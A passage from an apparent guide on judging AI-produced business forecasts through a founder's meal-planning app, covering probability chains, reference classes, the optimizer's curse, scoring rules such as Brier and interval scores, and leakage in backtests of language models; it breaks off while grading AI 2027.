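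Solatorio's example is a question about economic growth in the Philippines in 2024. The database gave 5.69201612823412%, and the model wrote 5.69%. The number failed the exact-match rule, so the reader saw a warning, but it would have passed a rule that allowed rounding to two decimal places. Because the display adds the marks, the model can't make a false number look verified by writing a tick beside it.

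The protection depends on how much rounding the rule allows. Solatorio's opening example of a harmful error is a model that gives this growth rate as 6% instead of 5.7%, but a rule that allowed rounding to whole numbers would mark the 6% as verified. The system also relies on the model to tag its numbers, and Solatorio reports only that early experiments suggest models do this reasonably well. A mark covers only the number, so the conclusion drawn from it may still be wrong, and the number itself will be wrong if the database is.

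Most of the important figures in the founder's plan would get no mark. The current version can't verify calculated numbers, such as the $432,000, although Solatorio suggests adding this later. Even then, the software would find the mistake only if it used the average number of subscribers. The 2,000 subscribers are a forecast, so no database yet contains a figure to compare them with.

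## Estimating a plan's chance of success before it is tried

The founder of the meal-planning app can improve on the plan's probabilities before he spends any money. He can multiply the probabilities of the steps, compare the plan with similar ventures, allow for having picked it from several drafts, and check whether its probabilities contradict one another.

### Multiplying the steps

The plan gives its four milestones chances of 90%, 85%, 80% and 80%. Each looks fairly safe, but the chance of reaching all four is only about even:

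$$0.90 \times 0.85 \times 0.80 \times 0.80 = 0.49$$

This multiplication is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

$$P(A, B, C, D) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A, B)\,P(D \mid A, B, C)$$

The plan's 80% chance of 1,000 subscribers may or may not assume a finished product. Suppose the founder asks, and the AI system gives 85% if the product is ready by month 3 and 35% if it is late. With the plan's 90% chance of finishing on time, the overall chance of 1,000 subscribers is still 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.80. The chance of both finishing on time and reaching 1,000 subscribers is 0.90 × 0.85, or about 77%, whereas multiplying the plan's own figures gives 0.90 × 0.80, or 72%. Success at one step usually makes success at the next more likely, so multiplying the steps' overall probabilities tends to underestimate the chance that they all succeed.

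If the founder doesn't know how the milestones depend on each other, he can say only that the chance of reaching all four is between 35% and 80%. It can't be higher than the chance of reaching the least likely milestone, which is 80%. It is lowest if no two misses ever happen together. In that case, the chances of missing each milestone (10%, 15%, 20% and 20%) add up to a 65% chance of missing at least one, which leaves a 35% chance of reaching them all. He can narrow this range by asking for each milestone's probability in order, assuming the earlier ones have been reached.

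Multiplying the chances of each step can also make a good plan look hopeless. Ten steps with a 90% chance each come out at 35%, but that is the plan's chance of success only if it cannot succeed without all ten. Similarly, the 49% is the chance that the app meets all four milestones as written, and the chance that the business succeeds may be higher or lower. The app could reach 1,000 subscribers late, in month 7, and still make money, or it could meet every milestone and then lose its customers to a free rival.

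### A 7% chance of halving colds

Astral Codex Ten describes an AI forecast that rests on a chain of this kind. Some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections, and the blog's author asked a FutureSearch system how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a 7% chance for the United States.

It explained that several things had to go right. Researchers would need something that works against more than 200 viruses. It would have to pass trials, win approval and reach most of the population by 2040. People would have to use it regularly, even though colds are mild. Someone would also have to measure the drop in colds, which the United States doesn't routinely count.

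The system's explanation gave no separate probabilities for these requirements. If all four were equally likely, each would need about a 51% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were, for the total to be 7%. On that assumption, someone who thinks people would happily use a nasal spray could raise the probability of that requirement to 90%, which would raise the total to about 12%. The last requirement is proof that colds have halved, which could happen without anyone being able to show it. Leaving out only that requirement would raise the total from 7% to about 14%.

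A second AI system, from Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the question. Their agreement makes it less likely that the 7% was a quirk of one system. But all three may have relied on the same evidence and made the same mistake, and there is little data on how well such forecasters do over fourteen years.

### Comparing the plan with similar projects

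An estimate built from a plan's steps accounts only for what the planner has thought of. In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the "planning fallacy", people's habit of making optimistic plans even when they know that similar projects have overrun. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5.

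The usual remedy is reference class forecasting, which Bent Flyvbjerg describes in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013). The planner chooses a class of similar past projects, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. In practice, the planner moves the original estimate towards the class average and widens the range around it.

Flyvbjerg illustrates the method with a story from Kahneman, who worked with a team on a new school curriculum in Israel. The members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months, but the work took eight years. After they had given their estimates, Kahneman asked the team's curriculum expert about similar teams. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He hadn't used this knowledge in his own estimate.

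According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner found that 91.5% of projects went over budget, over schedule or both. The average cost overrun was 62%. Among IT projects, 18% ran more than 50% over budget, and their overruns averaged 447%, which adds about 80 percentage points to the average for all IT projects. A manager who budgets for the average overrun will therefore set aside too much for a typical project and far too little for a disastrous one.

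Those figures come from large projects, but small firms also forecast badly. In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (2025), Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher collected sales forecasts from more than 6,000 American firms over five years. The forecasts were biased and too precise, particularly those from smaller firms. In randomised trials, better use of data and stronger incentives modestly improved the forecasts.

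*The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) lists Britain, the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland among the places where governments have used reference class forecasting for large projects. In Britain, the average cost overrun fell from 38% to 5% after the method was introduced. Other changes may have contributed, and the projects did not necessarily become cheaper, since a more realistic budget also reduces the overrun. A realistic budget is still useful to anyone who wants to know the cost in advance.

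The main objection is that people can argue about which projects are comparable. This matters a great deal, because Flyvbjerg and Gardner's average overruns range from 1% to 238% across 25 types of project. The meal-planning app also belongs to several classes. Suppose the founder finds these records:

| Reference class | Apps with 1,000 subscribers within six months |
|---|---|
| Subscription apps from small teams | 12 of 40 (30%) |
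| Meal-planning and recipe apps | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Apps by founders who had already sold one | 9 of 15 (60%) |

An optimist would pick the last row, so the best reply to the objection is to use several classes and choose them before looking at the results. All three rates here are below the plan's 80%, so that figure looks too high whichever class the founder prefers. How far he should lower it depends on what he knows about his own app. He has good reason to stay well above 30% if 600 people have already paid a deposit, but he should stay close to the class rates if he has only the plan's description of busy families.

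He should also check for missing cases, since apps that failed quickly often disappear from public lists, which makes the success rates too high. He can't simply replace the 80% in the multiplication with 40%, because the class includes apps that launched late and the multiplication requires the chance for an app that launched on time.

### Picking the best of many plans

The founder may have asked the AI system for ten plans and chosen the one with the highest estimated profit. Suppose all ten would earn $100,000, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $20,000. The highest of the ten estimates will still average about $131,000. He would choose that plan because of the error in its estimate, and on average it would earn about $31,000 less than estimated.

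James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect "the optimizer's curse" in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reproduces their results for up to ten options, and *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook figure for thirty. Applied to the founder's plans, they give:

| Plans compared | Average overestimate, in standard deviations | Average top estimate |
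|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 0.56 | $111,000 |
| 3 | 0.85 | $117,000 |
| 10 | 1.54 | $131,000 |
| 30 | About 2 | About $140,000 |

The proof is short. Let $V$ stand for an estimate and $\mu$ for a true value, and let $s$ be the selected plan and $b$ the one that is really best. Then

$$V_s - \mu_s \;\ge\; V_s - \mu_b \;\ge\; V_b - \mu_b.$$

The first step holds because no plan is worth more than $b$, and the second because no estimate is higher than $V_s$. If the estimates are unbiased, the last term averages zero, so the overestimate on the left averages zero or more.

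The optimizer's curse is weaker when the plans differ in value. In a *Correction to* their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) show that it weakens more slowly as these differences grow than they had first calculated. If three plans are worth $80,000, $100,000 and $120,000, with the same errors as before, the founder picks the best one 73% of the time. He still overestimates the value of his choice by about $10,800 on average, whereas the original calculation implied $4,400.

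AI systems make the problem worse because an extra plan costs almost nothing. A founder who paid a consultant for each plan might compare two or three, but with AI he can compare thirty in a morning. He will also have less time to check each one, so the errors will probably be larger, and the overestimate grows in proportion to them. With errors of $40,000, the highest of ten estimates would average about $162,000. Drafts that he rejected and asked the system to improve also count towards the number of plans compared, if he kept the version with the best numbers.

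Plans from one system also tend to share mistakes, such as the same inflated market size. Shared errors reduce the optimizer's curse because they raise all the estimates together. If half the variance of the errors is common to all ten plans, the top estimate averages about $122,000. But comparing the plans won't reveal the common error, which could make all ten estimates far too high.

To correct for the curse, the founder can move each estimate towards the average for plans of that kind. Let $m$ be that average, $\tau$ the standard deviation of the plans' true values, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the errors. The adjusted estimate is

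$$\hat{\mu} = \alpha V + (1-\alpha)\,m.$$

The estimate $V$ is the true value $\mu$ plus an error $\varepsilon$, so the adjusted estimate misses the true value by $\alpha\varepsilon + (1-\alpha)(m-\mu)$. If the errors are unrelated to the true values, the average squared miss is

$$\alpha^2\sigma^2 + (1-\alpha)^2\tau^2.$$

This is smallest when its derivative, $2\alpha\sigma^2 - 2(1-\alpha)\tau^2$, is zero, which gives

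$$\alpha = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{1+(\sigma/\tau)^2}.$$

If all ten plans are worth the same, $\tau$ is zero and every estimate becomes $100,000. If the true values vary as much as the errors, $\alpha$ is one half and an estimate of $131,000 becomes $115,500. With normal distributions, the adjusted figure is the average true value of all plans with the same original estimate, so choosing the plan with the highest adjusted figure no longer leads to an overestimate on average.

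Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, points out that the chosen plan's estimate is too optimistic, but the choice can still be sound. When all the estimates are equally uncertain, correcting for this optimism leaves their order unchanged, so the founder should still take the top plan but budget for less than its estimate.

The adjustment can change the order of the plans when some estimates are much less certain than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charity programmes whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved. Half had estimation errors of 50 lives, which gives $\alpha = 0.8$, and half had errors of 200, which gives $\alpha = 0.2$. Without the adjustment, one of the very uncertain programmes came top 93% of the time, usually wrongly. With it, the choice between the best-looking programme of each kind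 was right 75% of the time. A plan that depends on the app going viral should therefore have to look far better than one based on known advertising costs before it is chosen.

The difficulty is finding $m$, $\tau$ and $\sigma$. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* warns that the adjusted values still depend on earlier guesses, so the method could hide mistakes in those guesses. A company with many past results can use them to estimate these numbers. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that their version of the method reduced bias more than existing methods in tests at Meta. The founder has only his reference classes, but he can get new evidence about the winning plan, for example from a small advertising trial. That evidence doesn't carry the bias of the choice because it played no part in it.

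### Checking whether the probabilities agree

The founder can check an AI system's probabilities for contradictions before any outcome is known. If the system gives a 60% chance that the app will have 1,000 subscribers by month 6 and a 60% chance that it won't, at least one of the figures must be wrong. Someone who bet on both would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the app reaches 1,000 and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't, and would lose 20 cents either way.

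If the system gives an 80% chance of 1,000 subscribers and an 80% chance that fewer than 5% cancel each month, the founder can ask these questions in separate conversations:

| Question | Answer that fits the other figures |
|---|---|
| What is the chance of fewer than 1,000 subscribers by month 6? | 20% |
| What is the chance of at least 1,000, asked in different words? | 80% |
| What is the chance that both milestones come true? | Between 60% and 80% |
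| If the app has 1,000 subscribers, what is the chance that fewer than 5% cancel? | The chance of both, divided by 80% |

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models with ten consistency rules. They counted a failure when the contradiction was at least as bad as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. On questions from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the checks on opposites, 56% of those on rewording and 24% of those on whether two events would both happen. The model is two years old, so current systems may do better, although research published in 2026 still found such contradictions.

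More consistent models also tended to forecast more accurately. Violations of the most informative check, which links a conditional probability to a joint one, had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. For the check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so the founder learns very little from a model passing that check alone. Paleka and colleagues note that part of the overall relationship arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

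They then tried to improve a model's forecasts by removing its contradictions. The new forecasts were more consistent on the rules used to correct them, but not reliably more accurate. A forecaster who knew nothing could pass the checks on opposites and rewording by answering 50% to every question. A large contradiction is therefore a reason for the founder to distrust the figures, but small differences between answers are normal, and agreement should raise his confidence only a little.

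### Imagining that the plan has failed

All these corrections start from events that someone has already thought of. In a premortem, people look for other events by imagining that the project has already failed and explaining why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The leader announces the imaginary failure, each team member writes down reasons alone, and they take turns reading them out. The team then changes the plan. Klein wanted to make it safe for people with doubts to speak up.

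The evidence for the premortem is thinner than its popularity suggests. Collins, in *The premortem*, found that Klein had overstated the one study he cited. Klein wrote that imagining an event had already happened made people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. The researchers had found only that people gave about 30% more reasons, and hadn't judged whether they were good.

Later experiments are more encouraging. Collins describes one by Veinott and colleagues (2010), in which 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown. A premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons. In another, Gallop and Bischoff (2016) gave 101 programme managers and engineers a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Compared with teams that brainstormed, teams that held a premortem found more risks that experts rated both creative and plausible, and were better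 at spotting the serious risks that planners had missed in the real case behind the exercise. In separate field exercises, teams of army cadets made fewer fouls after a premortem than after a standard military review.

Lowering confidence helps only people who were overconfident, and it would make a founder who already underestimated his plan's chances less accurate. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) found another drawback in experiments with 2,345 people, most of whom predicted sports results or set health goals. Compared with imagining success, a premortem lowered people's confidence but led them to blame more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and made them no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

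The founder can do a premortem alone. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found no significant difference in confidence between students who did one alone and those who worked in groups, though a study of only 43 students could have missed a difference. He should write his own list before asking the AI system for more reasons, and include some failures that would be his own fault. If he writes "nobody could tell from our advertisements what the app does", he can check this by showing the advertisements to ten parents this week.

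## Recording forecasts and scoring them against outcomes

At the end of month 6, the meal-planning app has 620 paying subscribers. The plan gave an 80% chance of at least 1,000. That forecast failed, but even a perfectly calibrated source's 80% forecasts fail one time in five on average. To tell bad luck from overconfidence, the founder needs a record of all the AI system's forecasts, written before he knew any results, and a way to score them.

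### What to write down

A forecast log can be a spreadsheet with one row for each forecast. The row for the subscriber milestone might hold this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | On the last day of month 6, at least 1,000 subscribers have paid $18 for the current month |
| AI system's forecast | 80%; for the number of subscribers, an 80% range of 900 to 1,100 |
| Founder's own forecast | 40%; an 80% range of 400 to 1,200 |
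| Dates | Forecast on 2 March, before the launch; outcome due on 31 August |
| Model | Exact name and version, reasoning setting, web search on or off |
| Prompt | Full text, with any attached files |
| Resolution criterion | The payment company's report; free trials and refunded payments don't count |
| Who settles it | The bookkeeper, who hasn't seen the probabilities |

The founder has to write all this down before the outcome because his memory will change afterwards. People who know how something turned out tend to remember having thought it more likely than they did, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Without the 40% in the log, he might sincerely recall in September that he had never expected the app to reach 1,000 subscribers, or, if it had reached 1,000, that he had expected it all along.

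Scoring a forecast also requires its exact wording. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its writer's January 2026 prediction that AI systems would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of news about theorems proved by AI, she decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

The log must be complete as well. Suppose an AI system makes 20 forecasts at 80% and 13 come true. If the founder forgets five of the seven failures, he will count 13 successes out of 15, or 87%, and conclude that the system is too cautious.

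State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) describes a public log of this kind. Each prediction in this annual review of the field specifies an event, a threshold and a deadline. A year later, the report's writers grade every prediction as a hit, a partial or a miss and give a one-line reason, without editing the original wording. For ten predictions from 2025, they recorded two hits, five partials and three misses. The success rate is 20% if partials count as misses and 70% if they count as hits. The writers grade their own work and advise readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion", though a stricter resolution criterion would leave fewer partials.

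### The Brier score

The Brier score, which G. W. Brier published in 1950 for weather forecasts, is

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability of claim $i$ and $y_i$ is its outcome, 1 or 0. For 20 claims at 80%, each of the 13 true ones adds $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ and each of the seven false ones adds $0.8^2 = 0.64$:

$$\frac{13 \times 0.04 + 7 \times 0.64}{20} = 0.25$$

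This is no better than answering 50% every time. An answer of 65% every time would have scored 0.2275.

A forecaster can't expect to improve this score by exaggerating. If an event's true chance is $q$ and the forecaster states $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2,$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. Simply counting how often the forecaster was on the right side of 50% isn't proper, because 20 claims at 51% and 20 claims at 99% would get the same mark. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, accept such a count only as a sanity check.

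The Brier score also splits into three parts, which help to explain a bad result. Put the claims into groups with the same stated probability. Let $n_k$ be the number of claims in group $k$, $p_k$ their stated probability, $\bar{y}_k$ the share that came true, and $\bar{y}$ the share of all claims that came true. Then

$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-\bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{y}_k-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{base-rate uncertainty}}.$$

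Suppose a second system forecasts the same 20 claims. It assigns a 90% probability to 12 of them, of which 11 come true, and 30% to the other eight, of which two come true.

| | All at 80% | All at 50% | 12 at 90%, 8 at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.0012 |
| Discrimination (subtracted) | 0 | 0 | 0.1067 |
| Base-rate uncertainty | 0.2275 | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |
| **Brier score** | **0.2500** | **0.2500** | **0.1220** |

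The first two columns have the same score because 80% is 15 points too high and 50% is 15 points too low. The second system does better almost entirely because it separated the claims that came true from those that didn't. The founder could correct the first system's miscalibration by reading its 80% as 65%, but that would lower its score by only 0.0225, and he still wouldn't know which claims to doubt.

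Base-rate uncertainty depends on the questions, so this 0.25 is not comparable with the 0.081 that superforecasters scored on ForecastBench. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 even-chance questions and 50 about rare events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the even-chance questions scores about 0.125. A second forecaster knows only the 5% base rate for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even-chance questions, and scores about 0.1. The second forecaster has the better average, though someone who needs warning of rare disasters would much prefer the first.

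Judging forecasters by calibration alone can also favour the less useful one. In another of their examples, 100 cardinals elect a pope from among themselves. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance and is perfectly calibrated, because one in 100 becomes pope. Another gives five front-runners 10% each and everyone else 0.5%, and a front-runner wins. One in five of the 10% forecasts came true, so the second forecaster looks badly calibrated despite knowing far more. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly ranks the second forecaster (0.0085) ahead of the first (0.0099).

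### How much twenty claims can show

Thirteen successes out of 20 is 65%, but a short record is a poor guide to a source's long-run success rate. The simple formula for a 95% interval, which served for the analyst's 2,400 customers, is unreliable for samples this small. A better one is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

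where $\hat{p}$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of claims and $z$ is 1.96. For 13 out of 20, the interval runs from about 43% to 82%. It includes 80%, so the source may be well calibrated after all. If its 80% claims really did come true 80% of the time, it would still get 13 or fewer right in about 9% of such samples. The interval also includes 50%, so the same record fits a source that knows nothing.

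With 65 successes out of 100, the interval narrows to about 55–74%, which excludes both 80% and 50%. The founder could then be fairly confident that the system overstates the chances of success.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score of a forecast is

$$L = y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p),$$

which is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. It is zero for a forecast that was certain and right, and negative otherwise. The head-to-head score for bots and professional forecasters was 100 times the difference between two such scores. Researchers differ on whether to write scores so that higher or lower is better, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) points out, so a reader should check the direction before comparing two tables.

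This score is also proper, but it punishes confident mistakes much more heavily:

| Probability given to a claim that proves false | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.64 | −1.61 |
| 95% | 0.90 | −3.00 |
| 99% | 0.98 | −4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | −6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | −∞ |

On the 20 claims, the system that assigned 80% to every claim has an average logarithmic score of −0.708, while a constant 50% forecast averages −0.693. The two have equal Brier scores, but the system's logarithmic score is slightly worse because its errors were more confident.

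The logarithmic score suits decisions in which false certainty is ruinous, such as borrowing against a supposedly guaranteed contract. However, a single failed 100% forecast makes the score for the whole record infinitely bad, even if the failure was a typing error in the log. Paleka and colleagues show that when some outcomes are wrongly recorded, a forecaster can get a better logarithmic score by avoiding extreme probabilities. If 3% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, someone who correctly believes 99.9% will score better by stating 97%. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting both scores along with calibration.

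### Ranges and amounts

For quantities, the first test is coverage, the share of ranges that contain the outcome. About eight in ten 80% ranges should do so. Coverage alone is easy to cheat, since eight ranges from zero to a billion and two absurdly narrow ones would achieve a perfect 80%. The interval score also takes account of width:

$$S = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-x)\,\mathbf{1}[x<l] + \frac{2}{\alpha}(x-u)\,\mathbf{1}[x>u]$$

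Here $l$ and $u$ are the ends of the range, $x$ is the outcome, and $\alpha$ is the chance that the outcome falls outside, which is 0.2 for an 80% range. The expressions in bold brackets equal 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. Lower scores are better. With 620 subscribers, the two ranges in the log score as follows:

| Range | Width | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system: 900 to 1,100 | 200 | 10 × 280 = 2,800 | 3,000 |
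| Founder: 400 to 1,200 | 800 | 0 | 800 |

With a multiplier of 10, forecasters get the best expected score by giving the range they believe. Lowering the bottom of the range by one subscriber always adds one point and removes ten if the outcome lies below it. This improves the expected score as long as the chance of such an outcome is more than 10%, so the best range leaves a 10% chance on each side. A wide range can still score worse than a narrow one. If the app had reached 1,050 subscribers, the AI system would have scored 200 and the founder still 800.

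The founder should also divide each result by its projection. For subscribers, the ratio is 620 / 1,000 = 0.62. Over many projections, these ratios show whether the source tends to project too high or too low, which the interval score doesn't. An ordinary average of the ratios can mislead. If one result is half its projection and another is double, the ratios average 1.25, but their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1. Costs should be listed separately, because a ratio above 1 is bad for a cost but good for revenue.

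All these scores mean more beside those of a naive forecast, a simple rule that the founder chose in advance. For yes-or-no claims, he could use the success rate in a reference class. If that rate was 60% for all 20 claims, the naive forecast would have scored 0.23, and the AI system's score relative to it is

$$1 - \frac{0.25}{0.23} \approx -0.09.$$

The system did about 9% worse than someone using only the base rate. For monthly sign-ups, the naive forecast might be last month's figure. If a detailed projection can't beat that forecast over a year, it hasn't made the founder's budget more accurate.

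### Shared causes, disputed verdicts and new versions

The interval of 43% to 82% assumes that the 20 claims succeed or fail independently. Claims in a plan rarely do, because one late launch can sink several of them. Suppose the 20 claims come from four plans with five claims each, and outcomes within a plan have a correlation of 0.5. A rough correction gives the number of independent claims that would carry the same information:

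$$\frac{20}{1 + (5-1)\times 0.5} \approx 6.7$$

The interval then widens to about 30–89%. Twenty more claims from the same four plans would barely narrow it, but claims from new plans would narrow it considerably.

Shared causes can also put the wrong source at the top of a ranking. Paleka and colleagues imagine forecasters in 2023 who answer many questions about American politics in 2025. A forecaster who assumes the same winner of the 2024 presidential election in every answer has about an even chance of an excellent score. A careful forecaster who allows for both results will almost never come first. If the founder compares five AI systems on one plan, the winner may be the one whose forecasts all assumed an early launch. Tests from several starting dates would expose this.

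Some claims will have no clear verdict, because the payment company changed its report or two people read the criterion differently. The founder should decide beforehand how to handle these claims, and report how many there were. If two of the seven failures were disputed, counting them as successes would lower the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.19. Letting an AI system settle the claims saves time but adds errors. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for verdicts reached with the search engine Perplexity.

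If the vendor replaces the model in month 4, the founder should start a new record for the new version. Newer models have usually forecast better, so the old record is more likely to understate the new version's accuracy than to overstate it, but that is a guess until outcomes come in. While both versions are available, he can ask them the same open questions on the same day. If he asked the new one months later, it could use more recent information, which would give it an unfair advantage.

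### When the outcome is years away

A forecast of 10,000 subscribers in five years can't be scored for five years. Milestones give earlier evidence, and 620 subscribers in month 6 is already a reason to doubt the forecast. But a milestone is useful only if it is closely linked to the final result, and a firm can reach it in ways that weaken the link. Half-price offers could have brought the app to 1,000 subscribers, most of whom would have left when the price went up.

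Scoring forecasts before their deadlines creates another bias. If the plan lists ten events expected by December, some may have happened by August, but no forecast can have failed yet. Someone who scores only the settled forecasts in August will find that they all came true. The founder should wait until each forecast's deadline to score it.

*situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. Its author also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to defend an early grade by changing the criteria later.

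### Why tests on past events can flatter a model

To avoid a long wait for outcomes, the founder could test the AI system on past events, which researchers call backtesting. He could describe thirty apps that launched two years ago, ask how many subscribers each had after six months, and score the answers today. The scores could be misleading if the model's training data includes how those apps did.

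Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before that date and 98.0% for quarters after it, so the instruction made almost no difference. For quarters after the model's training cutoff in October 2023, it was right 40% of the time. That figure is very rough because at most about eight such quarters had passed. Still, the drop from near-perfect accuracy is hard to explain unless the model had memorised the earlier outcomes.

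Hiding names and dates doesn't solve the problem either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o a transcript of a company's call with investors, with the company's name, locations and all numbers and dates removed. The model still identified the company as the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the quarter as the first of 2018. Its memory was better for prominent companies, so an obscure meal-planning app would probably be safer to test than a famous one. However, the researchers warn that failing to draw out a memory doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

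Answers can leak in other ways too, as Paleka and colleagues explain:

- **The choice of question.** Someone might have asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows the test takes place in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and the testers already know the result. In two published datasets, at least 3.8% and 10% of questions had weaknesses of this kind.
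- **Web search.** Search engines often misdate pages, and today's ranking reflects today's interests. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about American politics, though the date became politically famous only in 2021.
- **The training cutoff.** Developers publish this date as a guide for users and don't guarantee it. GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November of that year when the prompt moved its cutoff to November. It may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed the plans in October.

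Tests built from old news tend to leave out failures because journalists stop writing about a company once it closes. Public lists of apps tend to leave out failures too.

Even a faint memory can improve a score considerably. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat a leaked forecast as a mixture of an honest forecast and the outcome:

$$P = (1-w)\,P_{\text{honest}} + w\,Y$$

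The remaining error is $(1-w)$ times the honest forecast's error, so the Brier score is $(1-w)^2$ times the honest score. Suppose an honest forecast gives an app a 40% chance of success and the app succeeds, for a score of 0.36. A model that gives the remembered outcome half the weight ($w = 0.5$) forecasts 70% and scores 0.09, which is 75% of the improvement it would get from knowing the outcome outright. The formula also implies that memory improves scores most when outcomes are surprising, which is when a good score looks most impressive.

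The usual check is to compare a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. In *MemTrial* (2026), language models divided money among types of investment, with an equal split as the baseline. Before the cutoff, GPT-4.1 mini's portfolios beat the equal split by 0.13 percentage points a month, but afterwards they trailed it by 0.10. They came out slightly ahead over the whole 71 months, so anyone who looked only at the total would have credited the model with some skill.

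Zhang and Stadie show why such a drop doesn't prove leakage. They scored five leading models on ForecastBench questions settled after the models' cutoffs, so no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions. Models have more information about the period just before their cutoff, and that information goes stale, so a model without leaked answers would show the same decline.

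Zhang and Stadie propose using outside evidence, such as a control model whose training ended before all the events in the test. If the questions are equally stale for both models, the control's drop in accuracy measures the effect of stale knowledge, and any extra drop in the first model measures leakage. This works only if both models lose accuracy over time in the same way as their knowledge ages, which nobody can fully check. When Zhang and Stadie applied their methods to current leading models, they found one clear sign of leakage, but no significant leakage at the cutoffs of five models that the simple check would have flagged. Lopez-Lira and colleagues go further and conclude that nobody can trust a model's economic forecasts for periods covered by its training data. Both papers prove that forecasts and outcomes alone are not enough to separate skill from memory.

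A model's memory can also harm its forecasts. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) found that models' forecasts diverged from market prices more because of confident but false recall of nearby facts than because of missing knowledge. The founder can reduce this risk by putting the relevant facts in the prompt.

Live tests, such as those run by Metaculus, avoid leaked answers, and they needn't take long. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) scores estimates of economic statistics that were collected from models before the official release. The founder can likewise ask each month for a forecast of the next month's sign-ups, cancellations and advertising costs, which would give 36 scored forecasts after a year. These would be a fair test of short-term forecasts, but only weak evidence about the five-year ones.

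### Grading AI 2027

A long narrative is harder to score than a list of milestones, because its authors tell one story and don't usually give each event a probability. In 2021, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published a scenario of the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says "He got it all right", and then lists exceptions. The scenario put American restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. It had an AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but that happened in 2022. Both predictions would have been true as claims that the event would happen *by* the given date, but they were well off as forecasts of *when* it would happen.

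Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group, followed it in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, which describes AI progress from 2025 through 2027 and includes many figures. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), they graded it themselves. For each figure they estimated a pace, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. Some results were:

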